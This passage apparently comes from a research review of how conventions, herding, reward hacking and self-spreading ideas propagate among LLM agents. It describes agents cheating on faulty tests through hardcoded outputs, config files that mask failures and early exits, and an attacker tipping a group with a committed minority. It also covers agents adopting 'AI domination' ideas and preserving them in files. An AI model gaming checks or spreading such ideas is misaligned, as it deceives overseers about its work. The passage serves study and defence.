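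Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and all of them answered one opponent. For a game with one opponent, the models recommend staying with the first name that works. If every pair had done that, the group would have split between several names. The reply is convincing about which name wins, since no text in the training data could settle that. It is weaker on whether training taught the models to coordinate, but this matters less for predicting how deployed agents behave, because they have had the same training.

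### A bias that first choices do not reveal

A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory, choosing between the letters Q and M, picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, which had picked M slightly less than half the time when alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups chose M 26 times and Q 14 times, but this is only weak evidence of a group preference, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

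Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to a mixed history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped, a neutral agent would choose Q equally often, but these agents chose it in only 45.1% of cases. By the third meeting, 56% of their choices were M, and feedback between matches and choices amplified this lead. The bias is therefore present in a single agent, but can't be detected by testing only its first choice.

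Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this fact to study much larger groups. For every possible memory, they extracted the probability that each of four models would pick each of two words, then used those probabilities to simulate agents. The simulations agreed closely with games between live models. The words were socially loaded pairs such as "her" and "his", so these results concern existing associations as well as arbitrary labels.

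Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial leanings, reversed others, and created leanings where there had been none. On their own, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group's choice also depended on the model. Between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical leanings.

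Small groups were unpredictable because a few early matches could decide the outcome, but large groups almost always settled on the same word. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share that settled on "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the result ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So if a thousand agents all recommend one supplier in every rerun, they may still have influenced each other, and only testing the agents in isolation can rule that out.

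A group that starts with a majority opinion may behave differently from one that starts without one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how an agent's choice between two opinions depends on the share of the group that already holds each, and separated the majority's influence from the model's own bias toward one opinion. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's bias tended to shrink. A large group that starts with a majority against the model's bias is therefore at least as likely to keep that majority as a small one.

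### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started with groups that all agreed on one name, then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. They looked for the smallest minority that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
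| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%. Among agents, the threshold varied by model. A group on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q with no outside pressure, while on Llama 2 the "minority" had to be two-thirds of the group. The agent figures are rough because the Llama 3 results come from three runs per test and the others from ten. For three of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

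In these games any agent could meet any other. Deployed agents usually deal with a few regular partners, though some agents have far more contacts, such as those that assign work to many others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on a network in which about half had four or five partners and a few had up to 100. The median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% of the group when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. The averages were higher (9%, 21% and 37%) because some conventions survived almost any minority.

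A few hundred ordinary agents that never change their answer would be enough for an attacker to use this method, if they were in the right places. The attacker would not need to hack an agent or hide instructions in a message.

The network also affected the threshold for randomly placed agents, but in different directions for different models. Overturning the convention that Phi-4 agents favoured took 29% of the group when it was fully mixed, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 24% to 31%. In two cases, the network also changed which word agents settled on. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" chose "she" in at least 95% of runs when everyone could meet, but mostly "he" when each had four partners. A developer who tests a group of agents under one pattern of contact may therefore learn little about how the same agents behave under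 another.

### When the agents run on different models

The groups above all used copies of one model, but in *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family, with eight agents running each. The labels were meaningless five-letter strings such as "fmhja" and "vokhg". At each step, one agent gave a label and another added it to its memory, which held the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt offered no points and did not ask the agents to agree. Before the game began, the researchers filled each agent's memory with a label assigned to its model, so the group started evenly split three ways.

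They ran 108 trials for each of seven model families: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. The strongest Gemma model won 78% of its trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In contests between two models, with 12 agents each, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 trials, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 32 of 48. A stronger model is therefore more likely to win, but not certain to.

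Within a family, the larger model is usually also more capable, so it is hard to tell whether size or capability gives it more influence. In a game between three models of similar size from different families, Gemma 4 31B won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%, which is too close to name a winner. Yet Qwen 2.5 32B scores only 69% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while Gemma 4 31B scores 85%. If general ability determined influence, Qwen 2.5 32B should have lost more clearly. This is only one combination of models, but it suggests that influence depends more on size, or on some behavior that comes with size, than on general ability.

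Some groups never agree. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), none of the 75 runs in which agents kept no memory reached full agreement, even briefly. A mixed population of Yi, TinyLlama and two Qwen models failed to agree even with memory, although groups of only Yi or only TinyLlama nearly always did. Adding different models to a group can therefore prevent a shared convention, which helps if the convention would be a bad one but is a problem when the agents need a common file format.

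### Why the stronger model's label wins

Minegishi and colleagues explain their result with a quantity they call assertion strength, *w*. It measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its own memory. If label *k* fills a share *m*ₖ of the memory, the agent says it with probability

*m*ₖ × [1 + *w* × (*m*ₖ − *S*)]

where *S* is the sum of the squared shares of all the labels. Suppose 60% of an agent's memory is one label and 40% another. With *w* = 0, the agent says the majority label 60% of the time. With *w* = 2.52, the value for the smallest Gemma 4 model, it does so 72% of the time, and with the largest model's 3.44, 77%. In the three open-weight families, where the researchers estimated it, the strength rises with size:

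| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

The researchers then treat the group like a ball rolling over a landscape. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the shares of the three labels in what the group says, its "energy" is

*E* = −½ (*w*₁*x*₁² + *w*₂*x*₂² + *w*₃*x*₃²)

Each *w* belongs to the model that started with that label. The landscape has one hollow for each label. When every agent says the same label, the energy is −*w*/2 for that label's *w*, so the most assertive model's hollow is the deepest. The ball starts at the balanced centre, where the ground already slopes a little. In the Gemma game, the largest model's label initially gains 4.3 percentage points in the time it takes to renew an agent's memory (about 20 rounds), while the medium model's gains 1.6 and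 the smallest model's loses 5.9. A label spreads faster the more agents say it, so the early lead tends to grow, but random choices can still push the ball into a shallower hollow.

The account fits the runs fairly well. Its predictions of how the group moves between rounds correlate at 0.65 with the actual movements, and the energy falls in about 85% of rounds. But the researchers estimated the strengths from these same runs, so the results test whether the account is consistent with them, not whether it can predict new ones. For the commercial models, the method could not distinguish the large model from the medium one.

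The account also has a gap, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. It assigns strength to labels, although strength belongs to agents. Once a large model's agents have mostly heard a small model's label, they assert it as forcefully as they did their own. Small models won 7% to 9% of trials, and in those trials the energy often rose when the account predicted it would fall. A corrected version, which applies each agent's strength to whatever label it is currently asserting, describes those trials better. But all the hollows in its energy landscape are equally deep, so it no longer predicts which label will win. Under this version, the large model's advantage must come from the start of a trial, when its agents' memories still hold mostly their own label.

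A sharper test would pair the smallest Gemma 4 model with Qwen 3.5's medium model, which has 35 billion parameters. If the strengths in the table carry over between model families, the Gemma model should win. Minegishi and colleagues do not report this pairing.

### One agent against one dissenter

In practice, agents usually exchange reasons as well as labels. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one agent disagrees with another. Two agents, a "judge" and a "peer", each answered the same two-option question and explained their answer. The questions asked whether a statement was positive or negative, whether a remark was sarcastic, or whether a common-sense claim was true. The judge then saw its own answer and explanation beside the peer's opposing ones, and answered again. The researchers repeated each case ten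 times and scored the shift in the judge's answers from 0 (no change) to 1 (it always switched to the peer's answer).

Most scores were above 0.5, so a single dissenting message was often enough to sway the judge. Average scores varied about twice as much between judges as between peers, so the judge mattered more than the peer. Gemma 3 27B was swayed most, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89. It almost never changed its answer when asked the same question repeatedly on its own, so that kind of consistency is a poor sign that a model will resist a peer's influence. Judges moved away from the peer's view in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task.

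Larger models had no consistent advantage here. When a large and a small model from the Gemma or Llama family disagreed, the small one was at least as persuasive. The small model had little effect on the large one only in the Qwen family. In the naming game, by contrast, the larger model led in every family. One plausible reason for the difference is that a peer's message here contains an argument. When the researchers swapped the explanations of Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both judges gave more weight to the gpt-oss explanation, even when it appeared under the other agent's role. Writing persuasively can make up for a small model's tendency to abandon its own position.

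### Songs with a visible scoreboard

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, through a public count of what others chose. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered people 48 unfamiliar songs in nine parallel online markets. Eight markets showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one did not. A song's success varied more from market to market when people could see the counts.

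Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 agents on 13 models. They used an AI music service to generate 48 new songs, so that the songs could not have been in any model's training data. They gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. Each agent chose four titles from the list, read the lyrics without hearing the songs, and decided for each song whether to recommend it. The agents acted one at a time, once each.

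The experiment ran 17 worlds for each model. In one, 1,440 agents worked without seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each title. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw that count beside every title, with the titles in random order. Eight "strong influence" worlds showed the counts too, but sorted the titles by them. All counts started at zero, so any popularity an agent saw came from earlier agents on the same model.

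To measure how far a world had moved from independent judgment, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares each song's share of recommendations in that world, *p*, with its share among the independent agents, *q*:

*D* = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

*D* is 0 if the shares are identical. If independent agents divide their recommendations equally between two songs and an influenced world divides them 90 to 10, *D* is 0.37.

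Showing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Most models diverged further when the list was sorted, but the ratio fell because sorting had a larger effect on people.

Worlds with the same model and songs also ended up with different hits. Models that do not write out their reasoning before answering were more than twice as unpredictable in this sense as people were. Reasoning models, which do, were only modestly above the human level on average, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly below it under strong influence. Two correlations show how much depended on the start. One compares a song's popularity with its share among independent agents, and the other compares the choices of the first 30 agents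 with those of everyone after them. Under strong influence they were:

| Population | With independent judgment | First 30 with later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents effectively determined the final chart, which had little to do with what Gemma agents recommended on their own. Weak language models evidently can give too much weight to a long run of agreement, a possibility that cascade theory had left open.

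The human charts improved as more people took part. In 15 of 16 worlds, popularity was closer to independent taste in the second half than in the first. The models' charts showed no consistent correction, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues caution that these charts might have corrected themselves in longer runs.

Models with higher scores on a general index of ability herded less. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data can't show whether reasoning, size or training is responsible, because there were 13 models and most of the top-ranked ones were reasoning models.

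The comparison with people is only qualitative because the two groups did different tasks. People listened to real songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their choices, while the agents read lyrics, had to choose exactly four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw them in a list. Before any counts appeared, the agents' recommendations were already more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. When the researchers let agents choose 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability both fell. The size of the gap between agents and people therefore depends partly on how many songs the agents must choose, a number the human experiment did not fix.

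One difference probably has the opposite effect. People favoured songs near the top of even a randomly ordered list, while most models barely did, so some of the human "herding" on the sorted list may be reluctance to read to the bottom. The "nine times" figure doesn't measure how much more suggestible language models are than people. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models had the same songs and instructions.

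### Do capable models lead and resist for the same reason?

Capable models lead in the naming game and herd less in the song experiment. These findings are compatible, since an agent that is slow to change its answer will both resist a crowd and keep repeating its own view to the others. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano took part in both experiments. GPT-5's label won more often than nano's, and its song recommendations stayed much closer to its independent ones than nano's did.

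Assertion strength exaggerates whatever majority an agent's memory contains. At the start of the naming game, that memory contains only the agent's own label, so the trait helps a strong model lead. The memory then fills with labels the agent hears from others. If the agent's own label has dropped to 40% and a rival's has reached 60%, the largest Gemma model says the rival label 77% of the time and the smallest 72%, so the stronger model follows the majority more often. The obvious common explanation, that capable models hold more firmly to their own memory, therefore works only for the opening of the game.

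Holding to one's own memory cannot explain the result of the song experiment, because the agents had no memory of their own. Each acted once, and the only record in its prompt was a tally of other agents' choices. Assertion strength alone does not explain the result either. If capable models simply amplified the majority in whatever they read, they should have herded more than weak models, but they herded less.

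Laustsen and colleagues tested the role of memory by removing the judge's own earlier answer and explanation before it reconsidered. With Llama 3.3 70B as the peer, the shift in Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76. With the roles reversed, Llama's shift stayed at 0.53. Seeing its earlier response therefore prevented most of Qwen's shift but made no difference to Llama's. When the researchers kept the labels but removed both agents' explanations, Qwen's shift rose from 0.13 to 0.53, which suggests that seeing its earlier reasons mattered as well as seeing its answer. The test covered only two models of about the same size and only the sarcasm task, so it can't show whether memory protects capable models more.

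A broader explanation that would fit both experiments is that capable models may be better at using whatever in the prompt is relevant to the task. In the naming game, the only relevant information is the list of labels an agent has heard, and a model that reads the list consistently also chooses labels consistently. In the song task, the relevant information includes the lyrics and the agent's assigned tastes, which give a model reasons to ignore the counts. For the naming game, Minegishi and colleagues attribute assertion strength to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Nobody has tested whether the same ability accounts for both results. One test would be to measure assertion strength in the 13 models from the song experiment. Another would be to remove the lyrics from the second stage. If the explanation is right, the capable models should then lose much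 of their advantage.

### What labels and songs leave out

In the naming game, an agent that chooses between "fmhja" and "vokhg" loses nothing by following the others. An agent that screens job applicants or approves payments has documents to check, rules to follow and possibly tools for finding out whether the others are right. These might make it much harder to sway, or they might make little difference, as with the judges that abandoned a consistent answer after one message. The naming game can't distinguish between these possibilities because its agents have no reason to resist.

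It also cannot show whether a group led by its strongest model makes better decisions. Where there is a right answer, a capable leader may help the group find it. In Laustsen and colleagues' tasks, which did have right answers, reconsidering an answer after hearing a dissenter improved accuracy mainly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on the easy task of judging sentiment. Small judges also gained more from large peers than large judges did from small ones. Reducing herding can also have a drawback. In their review of earlier work, Hashemi and colleagues describe a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which measures that made models resist wrong peers generally also made them less receptive to correct ones.

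The song experiment is closer to practice, since language models are used to recommend products from lists with visible ratings. But an agent faces no consequences for a poor recommendation, later agents get no data on whether listeners liked the song, and the final chart can't be judged right or wrong because song preferences are a matter of taste. In a purchasing system, late deliveries would eventually count against a bad supplier, and that feedback might stop a cascade that popularity counts alone would sustain.

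The results apply most directly to arbitrary decisions, such as what agents working together on software call a variable, which of two equivalent libraries they use and how they lay out a shared file. For such choices, a well-connected agent or a stronger model may well set the convention for the rest, and the group may keep it long after the reason for it is forgotten. Because the experiments used meaningless labels, they don't show whether an agent's preference for one job applicant, or its willingness to skip a safety check, would spread as easily.

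## Experiments on the spread of goals and rule-breaking between agents

Researchers have also tested whether misconduct spreads between agents as easily as harmless conventions, such as a group's name for a variable. They have mostly studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting the check's flaws instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether agents pick up this behaviour from their teammates. Vaid has a stake in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations, but fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance.

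### A test that honest code fails

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which listed a wrong answer as the right one, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to alter or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the test pass, for instance with code that checked for the test's exact input and returned the wrong answer.

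The first 14 experiments used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so only cheats were accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

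In the first round, when the record was still empty and nobody had planted any cheats, 133 of 408 agents (33%) in these teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

The lone agents behind the 7% figure had not received the sentence, so the jump from 7% to 94% combines two effects. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, with these shares of agents cheating:

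| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat roughly doubled gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate, which was already high. The effect of a teammate's example is clearer in the other two models, which rarely cheated beforehand.

All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

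### Permission or method?

An agent that sees a cheat accepted can learn both that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat. Vaid expected the approval to matter more than the method, because people break rules more readily when they see others' rule-breaking approved.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how it was labeled in the record. The odds of copying were 22 times higher when the cheat was labeled as accepted than when it was labeled as rejected, had no label, or was marked as accepted but later reversed by an audit. One line about such an audit cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although a model's stated reasons can omit the real causes.

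Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to look for signs that Llama 3.1 8B treated cheating as allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the labels.

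News about whether a peer was punished for breaking a rule can change how purchasing agents behave, even when it teaches them no method for breaking it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a regulation requiring them to use certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions described weak enforcement, news that a peer had paid a fine raised the share of lawful choices from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models.

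Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected, so permission alone can't explain the copying. Each agent could run the visible tests itself and find that the cheat worked, whatever the label. When Vaid removed both the labels and the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat. Seeing honest work fail also increased cheating. With no cheat to copy, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty.

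The two explanations are compatible. The acceptance sentence without an example led 44% of lone agents to cheat, and an example without any sign of approval led 64% of team agents to cheat. With both, the rate was 96%. Correcting the label would be enough to stop agents if they needed only permission, but if they also learn a method, the system may have to remove the cheat from the record, which Vaid recommends testing.

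### How far cheating travels

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, even though the new problem's record was empty. Agents whose first record was also empty cheated 32% of the time. Most of this carry-over depended on the conversation itself, since a fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

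Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. This experiment accounts for nearly half of the study's total of 20,111 agents, because Vaid counted each agent again in every round.

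Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Influence may not explain all of this gap. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but not which agents cheated later, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat.

On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, possibly because these networks never labelled a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, agents in large and small teams almost never cheated when their record was empty (2 of 314).

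Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Twelve networks are too few to establish that difference. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found the opposite for beliefs, which spread further in clustered networks. An agent's chance of adopting a claim rose sharply only once enough peers endorsed it, and clustering helps by surrounding an agent with several believers at once. A single cheat was often enough to sway Vaid's agents, so random links may help by carrying the cheat to new parts of the network.

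Cheats can also pass from weak models to much stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on flawed tests until they cheated. They then took code that two of these models had written for other tasks and gave it as examples to agents without that training. One source model mainly used a configuration file that made failed tests look like passes, and the other mainly ended the test program early. The configuration file spread more, probably because it resembles ordinary test setup. When Claude Opus 4.7 received ten examples from the first source model, 85% of its submissions were confirmed cheats.

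The source models could also spread cheating through plans. When the source model that favoured configuration files planned the work and other agents wrote the code, some coding agents running on each of the 13 models tested cheated. With an untrained planner, there was almost no cheating.

In another experiment, each agent received examples only from the agent before it, so only the first agent after the original cheater saw that cheater's examples. Several models still kept cheating on hard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents cheated more as the chain went on, and the comments justifying the trick became more frequent and more persuasive. On the full set of tasks, however, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats.

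Hu and colleagues account for this dilution in their version of the reproduction number, *R* = *kθ*/*u*, where *k* is the number of examples an agent receives, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one example is a cheat, and *u* is its chance of passing when no example is a cheat. With five examples and a *θ* of 10%, *R* is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80% of tasks without seeing a cheat, and 1.25 for one that passes 40%. A cheat with the same *θ* can therefore die out on easy tasks but spread on hard ones.

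### Reviewers and warnings

A reviewer can keep a cheat out of the finished product without stopping other agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one (34%) still cheated. The rate was 94% in the experiment where cheats were accepted, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

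Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review. Asking coders to check whether their own code really solved the problem reduced cheating by every model, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats, and several let through almost none when the coder could revise its work after a rejection. But even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, and most let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test.

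The same false signal can mislead an agent that assigns work. Several coordinating agents saw earlier code and test results from the cheating coder and from an otherwise identical coder without the training. They did not cheat themselves, but they assigned work to the cheating coder more often.

In Vaid's teams, an honest agent could warn the others in a chat by naming the faulty test and the rule. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the 256-agent networks, warnings reduced cheating from 30% to 12%.

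A note in the record was less effective than a chat message. When an honest agent left a note explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

### Ideas that ask agents to pass them on

A cheat spreads because it helps an agent pass a test, but some ideas come with an instruction to spread them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents adopt and pass on such ideas through ordinary conversation. Self-copying prompts go back to at least 2024, but many of the early ones relied on software that automatically stored and reused text, so they didn't need to persuade an agent.

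In the first set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent, which could only send messages, an idea they had optimised to spread. They tested four ideas. Concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI were mostly benign, while domination by one country and domination by AI were harmful. Before the session ended, each agent could record what mattered to it in a private memory file. A language model scored these files from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which required clear advocacy of the idea, counted as adoption.

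The benign ideas spread among agents on most models. Teams on Claude Haiku 4.5 that took up the cause of whales began planning software to interpret whale sounds. The idea of AI domination spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

Gemini agents that adopted a harmful idea often discussed converting or shutting out the others, and some wrote files meant to preserve the idea. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent a request to the cloud system that hosted it.

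Adoption depended heavily on the shape of the network. In the results above, the first agent could write to all the others. When it could write to only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest, adoption was low because that teammate usually failed to pass the idea on.

The second set-up tested longer chains. An agent that carried an idea met one that did not, and they could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept the agents' files, and paired each new carrier with fresh agents. An idea survived a step only if the new agent's files contained both the idea and something likely to make the agent spread it.

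Broad beliefs often changed as agents kept passing messages on. For instance, a message about American dominance became a reminder that agents depend on their computer's operating system. Ideas that called for a specific action, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files, changed less.

Agents also passed the idea on more often when they stored it in their instruction file, which they could edit and which the harness loaded into their system prompt at the start of every session. These agents passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it elsewhere. At 55%, the number of carriers keeps growing if each one meets at least two new agents.

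Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even when the researchers put an idea directly into its instructions, it refused to spread it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was almost empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so general ability does not guarantee resistance. The researchers had developed the ideas on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make other models look more resistant than they are, but their attempts to tailor ideas to Sonnet also failed.

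Agents that had been given a task spread ideas less, mainly because the work distracted them. They were also more suspicious when their instructions described the contact as part of a social network. In a mock forum, where ideas had to spread through posts, the researchers found none that spread beyond the first reader by text alone.

### What a short warning can prevent

The action ideas almost entirely stopped spreading when a few sentences in the system prompt warned the agent that some ideas spread from agent to agent and told it not to comply with requests to pass them on. Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran 15 rounds of automated attempts to defeat the warning, using more than 150 versions of the ideas, and none spread beyond the first new agent. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the idea to remove it from its own instructions. The researchers tested these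 attacks only against Claude Haiku 4.5, and they caution that more sophisticated methods might succeed.

The warning works because these ideas must include a request to pass them on, which makes them easy to recognise. Some influences spread without such a request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in one of six agents using text unrelated to it in meaning. The bias weakened as it passed through the group but did not disappear. A warning about requests to spread an idea does not help an agent recognise this kind of influence.

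In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with ordinary instructions drifted towards antisocial behaviour over repeated games with other agents. Repeating the system prompt as a reminder often made the drift worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that self-spreading ideas are a real but currently limited risk. An effective idea takes a lot of work to develop and may fail on another model, and developers' existing defences against harmful requests also work against harmful self-spreading ideas. Attackers also often have easier options. Taking over one agent in a coding team may give access to the machine the whole team shares, and on an open forum an attacker can post the same message many times. The researchers expect the danger to grow if companies connect many specialised agents and an outsider can reach the important ones only through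 other agents.

### Why the studies rank the models differently

The three main studies measured different behaviour:

| Study | Source of the first case | What counted as adoption | Adopted readily | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Usually a planted cheat, sometimes the agents themselves | Code that passed a faulty test in a forbidden way | gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-4.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Small models trained until they cheated | Code with a known trick that passed a weak test and failed a strict one | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
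| Papadopoulos and colleagues | One agent given an engineered idea | Files that showed the agent had taken up the idea | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied the behavior while Anthropic's model resisted it. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. With the source that spread cheating more, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of submissions, depending on the number of examples, and GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%.

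These results do not support a general ranking of developers, because the studies tested different model versions, and versions from one developer differ widely. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, cheated in only 15% to 17% of submissions under the same conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 2% to 4%.

The tasks also differed in how much agents needed to cheat. Vaid's faulty test had no honest solution, so an agent had to cheat or fail. Hu and colleagues' problems were solvable, so a strong programmer had less need to cheat. When Hu and colleagues let agents try again after a failed test, GPT-5.5 cheated in 15% of these cases with three examples and in 25% with ten. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 13% and 19%. A model that rarely cheats on the first attempt can therefore still be willing to cheat under pressure. Weaker models may have had low rates only because they could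 not carry out the trick.

A model that resists one kind of influence may not resist another. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most open requests to adopt an idea and pass it on, often because it treated the request itself as suspicious. But it cheated in 69% to 77% of submissions after seeing the contagious trick in other agents' code, even though nobody had asked it to copy anything.

### Starting a violation and continuing one

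None of these studies shows how often agents in ordinary use commit a first violation. Vaid's teams came up with their own cheats, but only after the researcher had given them an impossible test and told them that code that passed was accepted. In the other two studies, the researchers created the first case deliberately.

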